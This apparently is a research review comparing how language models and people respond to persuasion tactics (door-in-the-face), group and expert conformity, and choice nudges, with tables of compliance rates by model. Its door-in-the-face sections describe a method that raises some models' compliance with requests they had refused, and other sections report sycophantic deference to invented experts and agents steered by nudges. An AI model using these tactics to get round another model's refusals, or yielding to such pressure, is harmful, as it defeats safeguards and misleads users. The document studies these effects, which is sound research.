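In people, door-in-the-face works about as well as foot-in-the-door. Refusing a larger request makes some language models far more likely to grant a smaller one and others far less likely. Nearly all the evidence comes from Jordan, the first researcher to let models refuse the larger request. Earlier researchers had put the whole tactic in a single message, with no refusal, and it came near the bottom of their rankings.

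### Sixty questions and nine models

In each of the 60 target requests, the user asks for one unfavourable opinion about a class of institutions, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about problems it has known about for years. The user wants a single name and presents the question as a matter of opinion. In the larger request, which comes first, the user instead asks the model to rank every agency, declare the ranking objectively correct and call anyone who disagrees a fool or brainwashed.

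Jordan put each question to nine models ten times under each of four conditions:

- directly, as the first message
- after the larger request and the model's own reply to it
- after a harmless factual question on the same topic, such as what services advertising agencies offer
- after a larger request on a different topic, which the models usually refused too

The target question had the same wording every time. The two grading models were given only that question and the final reply, so they had no information about which condition they were grading. A half-answer didn't count as a yes. The lifts below are averages over the 60 questions, with 95% intervals that treat the question as the unit of analysis.

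| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After the larger request | Lift from door-in-the-face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% | +36.5 (28.2 to 45.0) |
| Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% | +25.8 (17.2 to 35.0) |
| Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% | +16.7 (8.2 to 25.7) |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% | +13.7 (4.8 to 22.7) |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% | +5.2 (−1.8 to 12.5) |
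| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% | −2.2 (−6.0 to 1.7) |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% | −15.5 (−22.7 to −8.3) |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% | −16.0 (−25.3 to −6.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% | −23.0 (−31.5 to −15.2) |

Asking for too much first has an effect of r = .37 on Opus 5 and r = −.34 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* reports a human average of .14 for promises and .08 for acts. An r of .14 would add about 13 points to Opus 5's baseline. Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 clearly exceed the human average on these questions, while the intervals for Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 include it.

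Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar baselines, so a floor or ceiling can't explain why they moved in opposite directions. They also moved in opposite directions on the same questions. On 29 of the 60, the tactic raised compliance on Opus 5 and lowered it on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it never did the reverse.

When Jordan collected the direct and door-in-the-face conditions again for a later comparison, all nine lifts came within about 2.5 points of the first set. But the second run used the same 60 questions, so it doesn't show whether the figures would be stable for other questions. Eight of the nine models are also unpinned, meaning that the company can change the version behind the name at any time, so the figures describe those models as they were in August 2026.

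Jordan concludes that the split follows company and model family, not size. All four gains are on Anthropic models, which would happen about 4% of the time if four gains fell at random among the nine models. But Haiku 4.5, also an Anthropic model, dropped by 16 points, so the company alone isn't enough to predict how a model will respond.

### Larger requests that Opus 5 partly granted

Opus 5 cleanly refused the larger request in only 57.5% of the door-in-the-face conversations. In many of the others, it gave part or all of the ranking. It answered the smaller question 42.3% of the time after a clean refusal and at least 97% of the time otherwise. A model that has already ranked the agencies has little reason to withhold the name of the worst one. The conversations in which it gave some or all of the ranking are closer to foot-in-the-door, and psychologists usually exclude people who accept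 the extreme request.

The gap between 42.3% and the 29.3% baseline understates the effect, because Opus 5's clean refusals came mostly on questions it was already less likely to answer. Comparing responses to the same questions, Jordan found an increase of 33.7 percentage points when weighting each question equally and 27.0 when weighting each conversation equally. Even the smaller increase corresponds to an r of about .30, twice the human average. Excluding conversations without a clean refusal barely changes the results for six of the other models.

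### Separating the refusal from the retreat

A lift in compliance after a refused request could come from following it with a smaller version of the same request, or just from the model having refused something. The condition with an unrelated larger request separates these effects, because the model has still just refused but the target question is not a smaller version of what it refused. In the table, the two effects add up to the door-in-the-face lift in the second run.

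| Model | Effect of an unrelated refusal | Further effect when the refusal is related |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | +16.8 | +21.5 |
| Opus 4.5 | +10.7 | +16.3 |
| Opus 4.8 | +0.3 | +14.7 |
| Sonnet 5 | −6.5 | +22.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | −12.8 | +16.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −11.8 | +8.2 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | −23.8 | +5.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −25.8 | +0.7 |
| Haiku 4.5 | −30.5 | +12.3 |

All nine models were more likely to answer a question after refusing a related request than after refusing an unrelated one, though the difference wasn't statistically significant for GPT-5.6 sol or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The effect of refusal itself varied between models. Haiku 4.5, for example, was much less likely to answer a question after refusing something, and it recovered only part of that loss when the question was a retreat from the refused request.

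Of all the model results, these most resemble the human ones. In Cologne, as in the original experiment, hearing two requests without a concession did not produce the effect. Feeley, Fico and colleagues, in *Is the Door-in-the-Face a Concession?*, also found that larger concessions went with higher compliance across existing experiments, though the earlier meta-analysis had found no such pattern. Nobody has run the equivalent test on models, which would vary how extreme the first request is.

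The harmless question lowered compliance by an average of 17.8 points across the nine models. Haiku 4.5 answered the target question 13.8% of the time after the larger request and 0.3% of the time after the harmless question. Using the harmless question as the baseline would therefore make a tactic that backfired look like a success. Jordan calculates that this baseline would change the conclusion for five of the nine models.

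Something similar happens when models work as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, gave seven open models up to 20 ordinary tasks, such as checking an account balance, before a harmful one. The models handled between 9 and 52 percentage points more of the harmful tasks safely after 20 ordinary tasks than at the start of a session. Most of the improvement came from the user's earlier requests. In one comparison, adding only those requests to an otherwise empty history made the models 17 points safer on average, while adding only the models' replies made them 8 points safer.

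But an earlier exchange doesn't always make models more cautious. When Jordan repeated the four conditions with requests from public test sets, the harmless question had no effect or a slightly positive one. The difference may be because the 60 questions ask for an opinion without evidence, which doesn't fit a conversation that has just begun with a factual question and answer.

### Requests for something usable

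The gains on Anthropic's models disappeared when the requests came from public test sets. Jordan gave six models 7,664 prompts from ten such sets and, for each model, kept the requests it sometimes refused and sometimes answered. No model became significantly more likely to grant a smaller request after refusing a larger one. The largest gain was 4.0 points, on GPT-5 mini. On Opus 5, compliance fell by 13.3 points. Only 30 requests qualified for that model, so the interval runs from −33.3 to 6.7, but it still excludes a gain close to the 36.5 points on the opinion questions.

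No conversational tactic could have changed about half of Opus 5's refusals, because they came from a separate filter. The filter stopped 794 prompts before or during the reply, while the model itself refused 790.

The opinion questions ask only for a judgement, whereas most of the refused test-set requests ask for something the user could act on, such as instructions, code or a message to send. To find out whether this matters, Jordan had models rewrite 265 refused requests for such material to ask for an explanation of the same topic instead. The model that had sometimes refused the original request then received the rewritten one four times, each in a fresh conversation. For 263 of the rewritten requests, the model answered all four times.

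Jordan estimates that the models would have answered about 29 of the 265 every time even if rewriting had made no difference, so chance can't explain the result. There was no control rewrite that changed the wording as much but still asked for usable content, so some of the effect could come from the new phrasing. All the original requests came from sets labelled harmless or controversial, so the result doesn't extend to clearly harmful requests.

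Rewriting a request in this way changes what the user gets, so it isn't a compliance tactic. Developers probably want a model to treat explaining a topic differently from supplying something to act on. Still, the result shows that the content of a request can matter much more than what comes before it.

The content of a request may also affect whether door-in-the-face raises or lowers compliance. In a separate batch of test-set requests, classified by graders who hadn't seen the outcomes, the tactic raised compliance by 20.5 points on requests for judgements or explanations and lowered it by 11.7 points on requests for usable content. But each request was run only once per condition. Across all 39 borderline requests for judgements or explanations, the pooled gain was 6.4 points, with an interval from −4.6 to 17.7. Nobody has yet shown a gain outside the 60 opinion questions, which all follow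 one template.

Even a single model's results may depend on that template. After the larger request, Haiku 4.5 was 16.0 points less likely to comply on the opinion questions, but 11.2 points more likely on 25 test-set requests for judgements or explanations. The interval around that increase includes zero, so this evidence is weak.

### What the first refusal rules out

Jordan's explanation is that a model tries to stay consistent with the reason it gave for refusing. If a model refuses to rank advertising agencies because no ranking could be objectively correct, and the user then asks only for its opinion, it can answer without contradicting itself. But if it refuses to write a piece of code because of what the code could do, the same reason applies to a shorter version.

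The reasons given in the refusals fit this account. Two AI coders read Opus 5's refusals when it was asked the 60 questions directly. Both attributed 53 of the refusals to lack of knowledge, and they never both saw a moral objection in the same refusal. A single coder found moral objections in all 20 of the test-set refusals it read. Before the main experiment, Jordan had predicted that the tactic would work on refusals due to lack of knowledge and fail on moral ones. The experiment couldn't test this because the 60 questions produced no clear moral refusals, and those questions differ from the test-set requests in many other ways.

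The account also doesn't explain the larger part of the puzzle, which is why an unrelated refusal raises compliance on Opus 5 but lowers it on Haiku 4.5. Jordan suggests that, for the Opus models, a modest request looks reasonable after they have declined an extreme one. This is the contrast explanation from the human literature, but it doesn't explain why contrast would work on only some models.

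Training after pretraining could be responsible. Armstrong compared two small Qwen models that share a pretrained model and differ only in their later training. When he strengthened each model's internal representation of an earlier yes by a fixed amount, the next answer moved towards no on 14% of questions in one model and 96% in the other. The experiment used yes-or-no opinion questions, not requests a model might refuse, but it shows that later training can reverse how a model responds to its own earlier answer.

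Jordan inferred the explanation from the models' replies, without access to their internal workings, so it's hard to tell whether the first refusal matters or just the outrageous request. Agent experiments by Sun and colleagues give some support to the second possibility, since the user's requests affected later behaviour more than the model's replies did. To test this, an experimenter could keep the larger request and replace the refusal with a neutral reply. If Opus 5 still became more likely to answer, consistency with its own refusal couldn't be the reason.

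Jordan also proposes inserting the same refusal with and without an offer to do something else, to test whether the offer itself affects how the model responds to the smaller request. Opus 5 ended 90.1% of its refusals with such an offer, compared with 66.2% for Haiku 4.5. The smaller request was far more likely to succeed when the offer already covered it, but this link disappeared after adjusting for the type of request and whether the model had really refused the larger one.

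The models that became less compliant may have recognised the tactic. Jordan doubts this because none of the 5,400 replies to the smaller request mentions persuasion. This is weak evidence, since the models that Meincke and colleagues found naming a tactic did so in the reasoning they wrote before answering, which needn't appear in the reply.

### Why a reversal is stronger evidence than a large effect

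The rise on Opus 5 could look larger than the human effect only because repeated runs of one model vary less than people do. In the threshold model, the same push would produce both effects if Opus 5's runs varied about 40% as much as people do. Low variation can make an effect look larger, but it can't turn a rise into a fall. The falls on Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro are therefore better evidence than the size of Opus 5's rise that models differ from people.

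The gap between the two tactics on GPT-5 mini doesn't depend on this variation either, because both experiments used the same fixed version of the model. The log odds ratio is 1.38 for Meincke and colleagues' foot-in-the-door and 0.21 for Jordan's door-in-the-face. Dividing the first by the second cancels the noise and shows that foot-in-the-door is more than six times as strong. Even if door-in-the-face were at the top of its interval, foot-in-the-door would be nearly three times as strong. The two tactics are about equally strong in people.

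The different requests in the two experiments probably aren't the main reason for the gap, because door-in-the-face also had little effect on GPT-5 mini when the requests were for usable content. The grading also differed, with GPT-5 mini grading its own replies in the foot-in-the-door experiment.

The other two models in both studies show the same pattern. Jordan reports that foot-in-the-door raised compliance from 26.2% to 86.1% on Gemini 3 Flash and by 15.9 points on Haiku 4.5. The published averages imply that Haiku 4.5 started at about 82%, so the tactic removed most of its refusals. Door-in-the-face did not raise compliance for either model on the opinion questions. A general tendency to give in to social pressure would have raised compliance under both tactics.

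People's responses to these particular questions are less certain. *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (2012) confirmed that door-in-the-face works on people when the request serves a prosocial cause. Naming the worst advertising agency doesn't serve one, so the effect on people could be close to zero. The cause may not matter to models in the same way. In 88 pairs of requests that differed only in who would benefit, Haiku 4.5 refused the prosocial version 74.8% of the time and the self-serving version 76.5%.

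People can also become less compliant after an excessive or illegitimate first request. Jordan says the models' compliance fell without such a request, but a demand to call everyone who disagrees brainwashed might well seem illegitimate to people. If so, the three models that became less compliant may have responded more like people than the four that became more compliant.

Nobody has asked people the 60 questions. If the larger request made people more likely to answer, three of the nine models would have shifted in the opposite direction. If it made people less likely to answer, four would have. If it made no difference to people, seven models would be responding to something that people ignore.

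## Agreeing with a group or an expert

People sometimes repeat a wrong answer after hearing everyone else in a room give it, even when nobody has asked them to. Psychologists call this conformity, and it underlies two of Cialdini's principles, social proof and authority. Conformity experiments use questions that models readily answer, so refusals don't complicate the comparison with people. Models follow groups and experts, sometimes more than people do. But they change their answers most when both the old and new answers are defensible, and when the group is plainly wrong, the newest models seem to resist it better than people do.

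### Asch's lines

In the 1950s, Solomon Asch seated a student with several people who posed as volunteers but worked for him. They took turns saying aloud which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. In 12 of the 18 rounds, the others all gave the same wrong answer. People who judged the lines alone made almost no mistakes, but the students in these groups repeated the wrong answer in 37% of those rounds.

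*Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) combined 133 experiments of this kind from 17 countries. On average, people followed the group on 29% of the rounds where it was wrong. The closest copies of Asch's procedure averaged 25%, so here too the original experiment found a larger effect than later ones. Bond and Smith also report an effect size of d = 0.92, but it can't be compared with the values of d for compliance tactics. People answering alone hardly vary, so Bond and Smith divided by the spread among people facing a group. The increase in wrong answers, about 25 to 37 percentage points, is a better benchmark.

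In the American experiments, conformity has declined since the 1950s, and people conformed less when the group's answer was further from the truth. But the effect is still easy to find. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* (Capuano and Chekroun, 2024) reports that 59% of participants in a recent repeat in Bosnia and Herzegovina conformed at least once, compared with 75% of Asch's participants.

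Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 202 students in Bern and found an error rate of 33%. When they paid one Swiss franc for each correct answer, the rate fell to 25%. They also asked yes-or-no questions about politics. When the group said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of students said so too, compared with 29% when the group said unions shouldn't. Across five such questions, the gap averaged 38 points. Because the groups pushed in opposite directions, the average shift from what students would have said alone is half that gap, or 19 points.

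### Learning from others or fitting in

In 1955, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons for conforming. Under informational influence, people treat others' answers as evidence, like a tourist who picks the busier of two restaurants. Under normative influence, people want the group's approval, or at least to avoid looking foolish, and may say something they don't believe. Asch's lines were easy to judge, so psychologists usually attribute most of his result to normative influence. The effect of payment in Bern fits this explanation, since the money gave participants a reason to say what they saw.

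*Group Size and Conformity* (Bond, 2005) describes an argument that the effects of information and social pressure should depend differently on the size of the group. The first person to disagree provides the most information, and each further person adds less. Social pressure should build more slowly at first, because disagreeing with three people is more awkward than disagreeing with one. Asch found roughly the pattern expected from social pressure. One or two people had little effect, three had nearly the full effect, and more than three added nothing.

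Bond's meta-analysis of 125 experiments found that the effect of group size on conformity depended on whether people sat face to face with the group and whether they answered publicly. The human experiments most like prompting a model are those in which people read the answers of others who aren't in the room. In one such experiment that Bond lists, 300 students gave opinions, and conformity rose as the group grew to four people, then stayed level up to twelve.

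### A missing word

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, replaced Asch's lines with sentences that had a word missing. Six models each filled in every blank 100 times, and any word a model wrote at least five times counted as one it favoured. Another model then supplied words that the tested model had never written: near synonyms of its top choice, words with some of the same meaning, and words with a very different meaning.

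Each question offered two of these words and two fillers. The model answered it 100 times alone and 100 times after reading the answers of invented participants, who all chose whichever of the two words the model had chosen less often. With ten participants, the share of answers matching the group rose by:

- 49 points when the group chose another word that the model already favoured
- 30 points when it chose a near synonym of the model's top word
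- 24 points when it chose a word with some of the same meaning
- 0 points when it chose a word far in meaning

A single participant produced a 22-point shift towards a favoured word. The shifts levelled off at about five participants, much as they did among the 300 students.

For favoured words, the shift with ten participants varied by model, from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Some of this variation may come from the questions, which differed because each model chose between its own favourite words. Gemini 4 Argon had only two such questions, while Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had eight each.

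The words far in meaning are the closest equivalent to the wrong lines in Asch's experiments. People repeat a plainly wrong answer a quarter to a third of the time, but these models almost never did. When the models did change their answer, the new one usually wasn't wrong. For example, both "breathtaking" and "spectacular" fit a sentence about the kind of view that hikers have heard stories of. OpenAI's GPT-6 sol never chose "spectacular" when answering alone, but it did so 99% of the time after two participants had chosen it.

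The closest human comparison is therefore the 19-point shift in political opinions, which also have no correct answer. The models' 49-point shift is much larger, but repeated runs of one model vary less than a room of students. Very low variation would explain the jump from 0% to 99%. Without human answers to the same sentences, it isn't clear whether the models gave the group more weight than people would.

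The lack of movement towards far words may show only how unlikely those words were to begin with, and not that the models responded to how reasonable a suggestion was. A fixed push towards whatever the group said would produce a similar pattern. Suppose the group multiplies the odds of its word by 20. A word that the model would choose 30% of the time rises to 90%, and one it would choose 1% of the time rises to 17%. A word it would choose 0.01% of the time rises only to 0.2%, so it would usually not appear in a hundred runs.

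Rajasekaran and Vasileiou call the shifts towards favoured words "informational" and the shifts towards other words "normative", using the terms only as labels for the two settings. One participant produced nearly half of the full shift towards favoured words, but only about a fifth of the shift towards words with some of the same meaning. The fixed push predicts this difference, because a word that starts near 0% needs several pushes before any change is visible. The effect of group size is therefore poor evidence that a model wants to fit in, even though it seems to match the labels.

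A group's choice could also make a model less likely to choose the same answer. In a sentence about an almost empty gallery, one model chose "deserted" 43% of the time when answering alone and 2% of the time after ten participants had chosen it. Only two of the several hundred questions showed a significant reversal.

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that someone could lead a model to a distant answer through a series of small, plausible steps. They didn't test this, and one of their results counts against it. When the models chose between a word with some of the original meaning and a word far from it, the group moved them by less than one point, so the last step to a distant answer would be the hard one, at least with steps of that size.

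### People and models rating the same statements

*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison. In an earlier experiment, 341 people rated how much they believed statements about immigration or about oil and fuel, saw other participants' ratings, and could then change their own. Proma and colleagues gave 12 openly available models the same statements and the same ratings from others, and told each model to answer as one of the 341 people, described by demographic details and a short personality test.

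The measure of social influence was the correlation between how far a respondent's first rating was from the average of the others' ratings and how far the respondent then moved. This correlation was about .32 for people. It was higher for 11 of the 12 models, and significantly higher for eight. It averaged .47 for models that answer directly and .37 for models that reason first. Most of that difference comes from one reasoning model, Qwen3 4B, which had a correlation of −.02. Without it, the reasoning models average .45.

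This is evidence of amplification, since people and models saw the same material, but the experiment's design could have exaggerated it. The model had to consider its neighbours' opinions and write a sentence or two "explaining your update", a phrase in the prompt that presumes there will be one. The models were also playing people described in little detail, which gave them little reason to keep their views.

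The measure can be high even if the others' ratings have no influence. A respondent who happens to give an unusually high first rating will probably be above the others' average, and will probably give a lower one when asked again. If respondents picked both ratings at random and the others' average barely varied, the correlation would be about .7. Proma and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 1.2, which makes answers more random than usual, but the second prompt reminded each model of its first rating and the reason for it, so the problem is probably much smaller than in this extreme case. Asking people and models to reconsider without showing them anyone else's ratings would show how large it is.

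Two thirds of the statements were false, and the reasoning models started out more sceptical of them than people were. When those models shifted towards their human neighbours' views, they must often have become less accurate.

### Experts, friends and other models

Models' answers depend strongly on who makes up the group. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave four models 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three collections, covering reading comprehension, reasoning and moral judgement. The user claimed to have asked a number of friends, experts or other language models the same question and to have received the same answer from all of them, which was wrong half the time.

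When nine experts gave a wrong answer, the models gave the same answer 36.5% of the time on reading questions, 39.0% on reasoning questions and 63.9% on moral questions. When the wrong answer came from nine other language models, the rates were 16.0%, 15.5% and 38.7%. Nine friends had about the same effect as nine language models.

These figures include mistakes the models would have made anyway, since they got 10% to 12% of the reading questions wrong with no group present. Nine friends or nine language models therefore added only about five percentage points of error, far less than Asch's groups did. Nine experts added about 25 points, the same as in the closest replications of his experiment. The questions were harder than judging lines, which should have made the models easier to sway.

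In a second experiment, one human and one language model gave opposite answers. Models rarely changed their answers, but when they did, they sided with a human expert 81% to 95% of the time, depending on the collection. When the human was a friend, they sided with the other language model more than half the time. People also seem to give less weight to machines. Capuano and Chekroun list an experiment in which people conformed to other humans but not to humanoid robots.

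Bajaj and Tiganj describe the effect as sensitivity to how the source is framed, because the groups were right only half the time and so carried no information on average. But the models had no way to detect that. They were told that nine specialists agreed, and nine real specialists who agree are usually right. Someone who is 90% sure of an answer should change it if even one expert who is right 95% of the time disagrees. By that standard, models that follow nine experts on about a third of questions change their answers too rarely. Their resistance may still be reasonable, since the answer to a reading question is often in the passage, and a user can invent nine experts as easily as one.

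Bajaj and Tiganj also examined the probabilities that one model, Llama 3.3 70B, assigned to "yes" and "no". On the reading questions, when nine experts gave a wrong answer, the odds Llama assigned to that answer rose by a factor of about 2,900. The factor was about 40 for nine language models and about 10 for nine friends. If the nine sources are independent, these adjustments are right when each expert is correct about 71% of the time, each language model 60% and each friend 56%. These percentages are rough because a model's probabilities don't always reflect its confidence, but they don't suggest that Llama gives experts too much weight.

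### When the right amount of trust is known

It is easier to judge whether a model overreacts when the experimenter specifies how reliable each source of information is. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) tested nine models this way, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompt gave each model one clue of its own and the decisions of one to three advisers, along with the accuracy of each. In the medical task, for example, the model chose between two diagnoses based on one symptom and the opinions of other clinicians.

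According to probability theory, a source with accuracy q should multiply the odds of what it supports by q / (1 − q), so an adviser who is right 70% of the time should multiply them by 2.3. The study estimated the weight that models gave to each source on a logarithmic scale, where these effects add up. A weight of 1 is correct, and a higher weight means that the models relied on the source too much. Raising the correct multiplier to the power of the weight gives the multiplier that the models in effect used, and the table adds the accuracy this implies.

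| Task | Stated accuracy | Weight on advisers | Accuracy assumed for advisers | Weight on own clue | Accuracy assumed for own clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 1.55 | 58% | 0.81 | 54% |
| Medical | 67% | 0.66 | 61% | 0.57 | 60% |
| Investment | 70% | 0.71 | 65% | 0.85 | 67% |

The models gave the advisers too much weight only in the legal task, where every source was barely more accurate than chance. The study interprets this as a shift under high uncertainty from weighing evidence to something like normative influence. However, the models treated weak advisers as slightly more accurate than stated and good ones as slightly less accurate, as if adjusting each towards a typical figure of about 60%. This suggests a simpler explanation for much of the excess weight. A difference of only three percentage points between assumed and stated accuracy is enough to produce a weight of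 1.55, which looks like serious overreaction.

Hedging doesn't explain all the results. In the legal task, the models gave their own clue about half the weight they gave an adviser, though the two were equally reliable. When the two sides balanced exactly, the models went with their own clue only 40% of the time, compared with 54% in the medical task and 61% in the investment task. This is the best evidence in the study for a pull towards the group. But the tasks differed in their clues as well as their uncertainty. The legal clue was either a lack of direct evidence or some circumstantial evidence, and a model might find either less convincing than a colleague's verdict, whatever the stated percentages. Running the legal task with 70% accuracy would settle this.

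The models gave human and AI advisers almost identical weights in all three tasks. The models in Bajaj and Tiganj's study strongly preferred human experts, but their prompts didn't state how accurate each source was. The two results suggest that models use the word "expert" as a clue to accuracy and stop relying on it when the prompt gives the accuracy directly, as a sensible listener would. However, the studies used different models, and the advisers in the second were all equally experienced, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

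On this evidence, models mostly seem to update reasonably on other people's answers, though they tend to accept unverified claims about who gave those answers. Proma and colleagues' comparison is the main evidence that models give way more than people. But a model that updates sensibly could also give way more than people, because people tend to give too little weight to advice that conflicts with their own view.

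None of these experiments gave models a group whose answers were clearly uninformative. An experimenter could tell the model that the participants had picked their answers by rolling dice. A model that treats answers as evidence should then ignore them, so any remaining shift toward the group's answers would come from a habit of agreeing or repeating. Experimenters could tell people the same thing, and any remaining shift would show how much of their conformity comes from wanting to fit in.

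## People and models given the same experiments

Many language models respond more strongly to small cues than people given the same experiments. But models also exaggerate experimental effects unrelated to influence, so a strong response to a cue doesn't by itself show that a model is unusually sensitive to social pressure.

### Why a shared task is better evidence

Most comparisons of how people and models respond to compliance tactics draw on separate studies of each. The human averages come mainly from studies in which strangers ask for donations or an afternoon's help, while the model results come from studies in which users ask for insults or restricted information. When the results differ, the cause could be the request, the script or the scoring. In a shared task, people and models get the same options and cue, and the experimenter scores their choices the same way.

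*Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment that gave people and a model the same influence task. In it, 1,000 people and 1,000 simulated participants, produced by prompting GPT-3, rated statements such as "The Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches". Both groups rated a statement as truer if they had already rated it on something else, such as how interesting it was. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. Earlier exposure had no such effect on ratings of interest, importance or cheerfulness in either group. It would be hard to establish from separate experiments that the model matched people on all of these ratings.

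A shared task doesn't solve the problem that runs of one model vary less than people do.

### The basket game

The most detailed task given to both people and models tests nudges, which steer choices by changing how options are presented without removing any. Cherep, Maes and Singh tested eight models in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) and extended the work to fourteen in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (2026). They used a game that Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths had designed for people, and compared the models with its original players.

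The player sees a table in which each column is a basket and each row is a prize worth a stated number of points. Each cell hides how many of that prize the basket contains, from 0 to 10. Revealing a cell usually takes two points off the player's score. The player then chooses a basket and earns the value of its contents minus these deductions. Choosing at random earns 150 points on average, and the best strategy earns about 184. The models played a text version of the game, with 300 to 340 rounds for each nudge and style of prompt.

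There were four nudges:

- Default: the player can accept or decline a preselected basket, which is the one with the most prizes regardless of their value.
- Suggestion: a message recommends a random basket and reveals one of its best cells for free. An early suggestion comes before the player chooses, while a late one adds an extra basket afterwards.
- Highlighting: cells in one randomly chosen row cost one point to reveal instead of three.
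- Helpful reveals: the game starts with six cells uncovered, three of them picked to be as useful as possible to a human player.

The table covers the first three. A highlight is poor when a different row has the most valuable prize.

| Nudge | Measure | People | Models well above people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Chose the default basket | 88% | 94% to 100% |
| Early suggestion | Chose the suggested basket | 35% | Up to 99% |
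| Late suggestion | Chose the suggested basket | 25% | 42% to 77% |
| Poor highlight | Looked first in the highlighted row | 57% | 83% to 100% |

Seven of the fourteen models accepted the default significantly more often than people did. Eight models exceeded people on early suggestions, and eight did on poor highlights. In the 2025 preprint, Claude 3 Haiku's rate for early suggestions was 99%.

The default raised the rate at which people chose the same basket from 51% to 88%, a rise of 37 points and an odds ratio of 7. Most language models had similar baselines, and going from 51% to 99% would be a rise of 48 points but an odds ratio of about 95. In the threshold model, an equal push would produce both odds ratios if a language model's choices varied about 40% as much as people's.

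Cherep and colleagues also reduced the variation by setting the temperature to 0.2 wherever a model allowed it. If a single draw decides the choice, the lower temperature raises the odds to the fifth power, so a 60% preference at a temperature of 1.0 becomes 88%. But temperature can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI's reasoning models don't offer the setting, and two of them, o3 Mini and GPT-5 Mini, still chose the default at least 99% of the time.

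Accepting every default was also a good way to play. In the preprint, four models that always ended up with the default basket earned about 179.5 points, compared with 174.9 for people, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. People accepted the default about equally often whether or not it was the best basket.

Suggestions are a better test of overreaction because the recommended basket is chosen at random. A player who ignored an early suggestion would still choose that basket about one time in six. People chose it about twice that often, and some models nearly always did. The free reveal gives a player some reason to consider the basket, but not to choose it every time.

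The timing of a suggestion doesn't change its value, but it strongly affected how some models responded. O3 Mini accepted early suggestions more often than people did, but it accepted only 7% of late ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 13% of late suggestions, and people accepted 25%. Late suggestions came after the model had chosen a basket, and that choice was in its input. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 gave extra weight to its own earlier answer when that answer was visible. A similar tendency could explain why these two models rarely switched, but not why other models switched more often than people.

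The highlight result is harder to interpret because the highlighted row cost less to search, so a player who looked there first was responding partly to the lower cost. Two older models also ignored highlights that would have helped them. When the highlighted row had the most valuable prize, people looked there first 94% of the time, compared with 24% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% for Claude 3 Haiku.

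Most models responded to the fourth nudge similarly to people. As the starting information improved, people's average score rose from 163 to 170 to 175 points, and GPT-5's rose from 172 to 177 to 180.

Some of the models' sensitivity to nudges may reflect bad play. GPT-3.5 Turbo rarely revealed any cells, so it had little except the nudge to guide its choice. GPT-4o Mini spent points to uncover whole rows or columns, and without a default it earned 143 points, fewer than random choice would. In the preprint, Cherep and colleagues suggest that sycophancy, a learned tendency to please the user, may also contribute. The later paper treats the two as related but distinct, because the cue in the game comes from the task and not from someone's stated opinion.

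### What more reasoning changes

The strongest reasoning models came much closer to people. GPT-5, o3 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet didn't differ significantly from people in how often they followed defaults, suggestions or poor highlights. But a difference could have gone undetected, because each model played only about 100 games with an early suggestion under each style of prompt. Even without other sources of error, a 35% acceptance rate would be uncertain by about nine percentage points either way.

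Changing how much a model reasons gives clearer evidence, because the model stays the same. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 chose the default 99% of the time and the early suggestion 64% of the time. With medium reasoning, it chose the default less often than people did. But more reasoning didn't always help. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more likely to follow a poor highlight with medium reasoning than with low.

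More reasoning was also expensive. With GPT-5 in the default game, low reasoning cost nearly 30 times as much as minimal reasoning, and medium cost about 100 times as much. Manuel Cherep told Dolan (2026), in *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*, that developers can potentially detect and remove malicious attacks, whereas nudges are a normal part of the settings where agents make decisions.

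Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, tested newer models in an online grocery shop adapted from an experiment on people. Agents running on six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, chose between two products in each of six categories. Half of the agents saw a nudge towards one set of products and half towards the other, so if the nudges had no effect, agents would have followed them 50% of the time.

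Agents kept a preselected product 92% of the time without reasoning and 86% of the time with high reasoning. When a label said a product had the highest customer satisfaction, they chose it 96% of the time without reasoning and 98% with it. Halimeh and colleagues report that the agents responded more strongly than the people in the original experiment.

The researchers conclude that reasoning changes which cues influence an agent without making it more robust. Another interpretation is that reasoning helps models tell useful cues from useless ones. An agent choosing between two similar cartons of milk has good reason to use customer satisfaction scores, because they are evidence of quality and a preselected box is not. People in a hurry might overlook those scores. To separate these explanations, experimenters could tell the agent that the scores were random and see whether reasoning still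 strengthened their effect.

### Ratings, prices and persuasion

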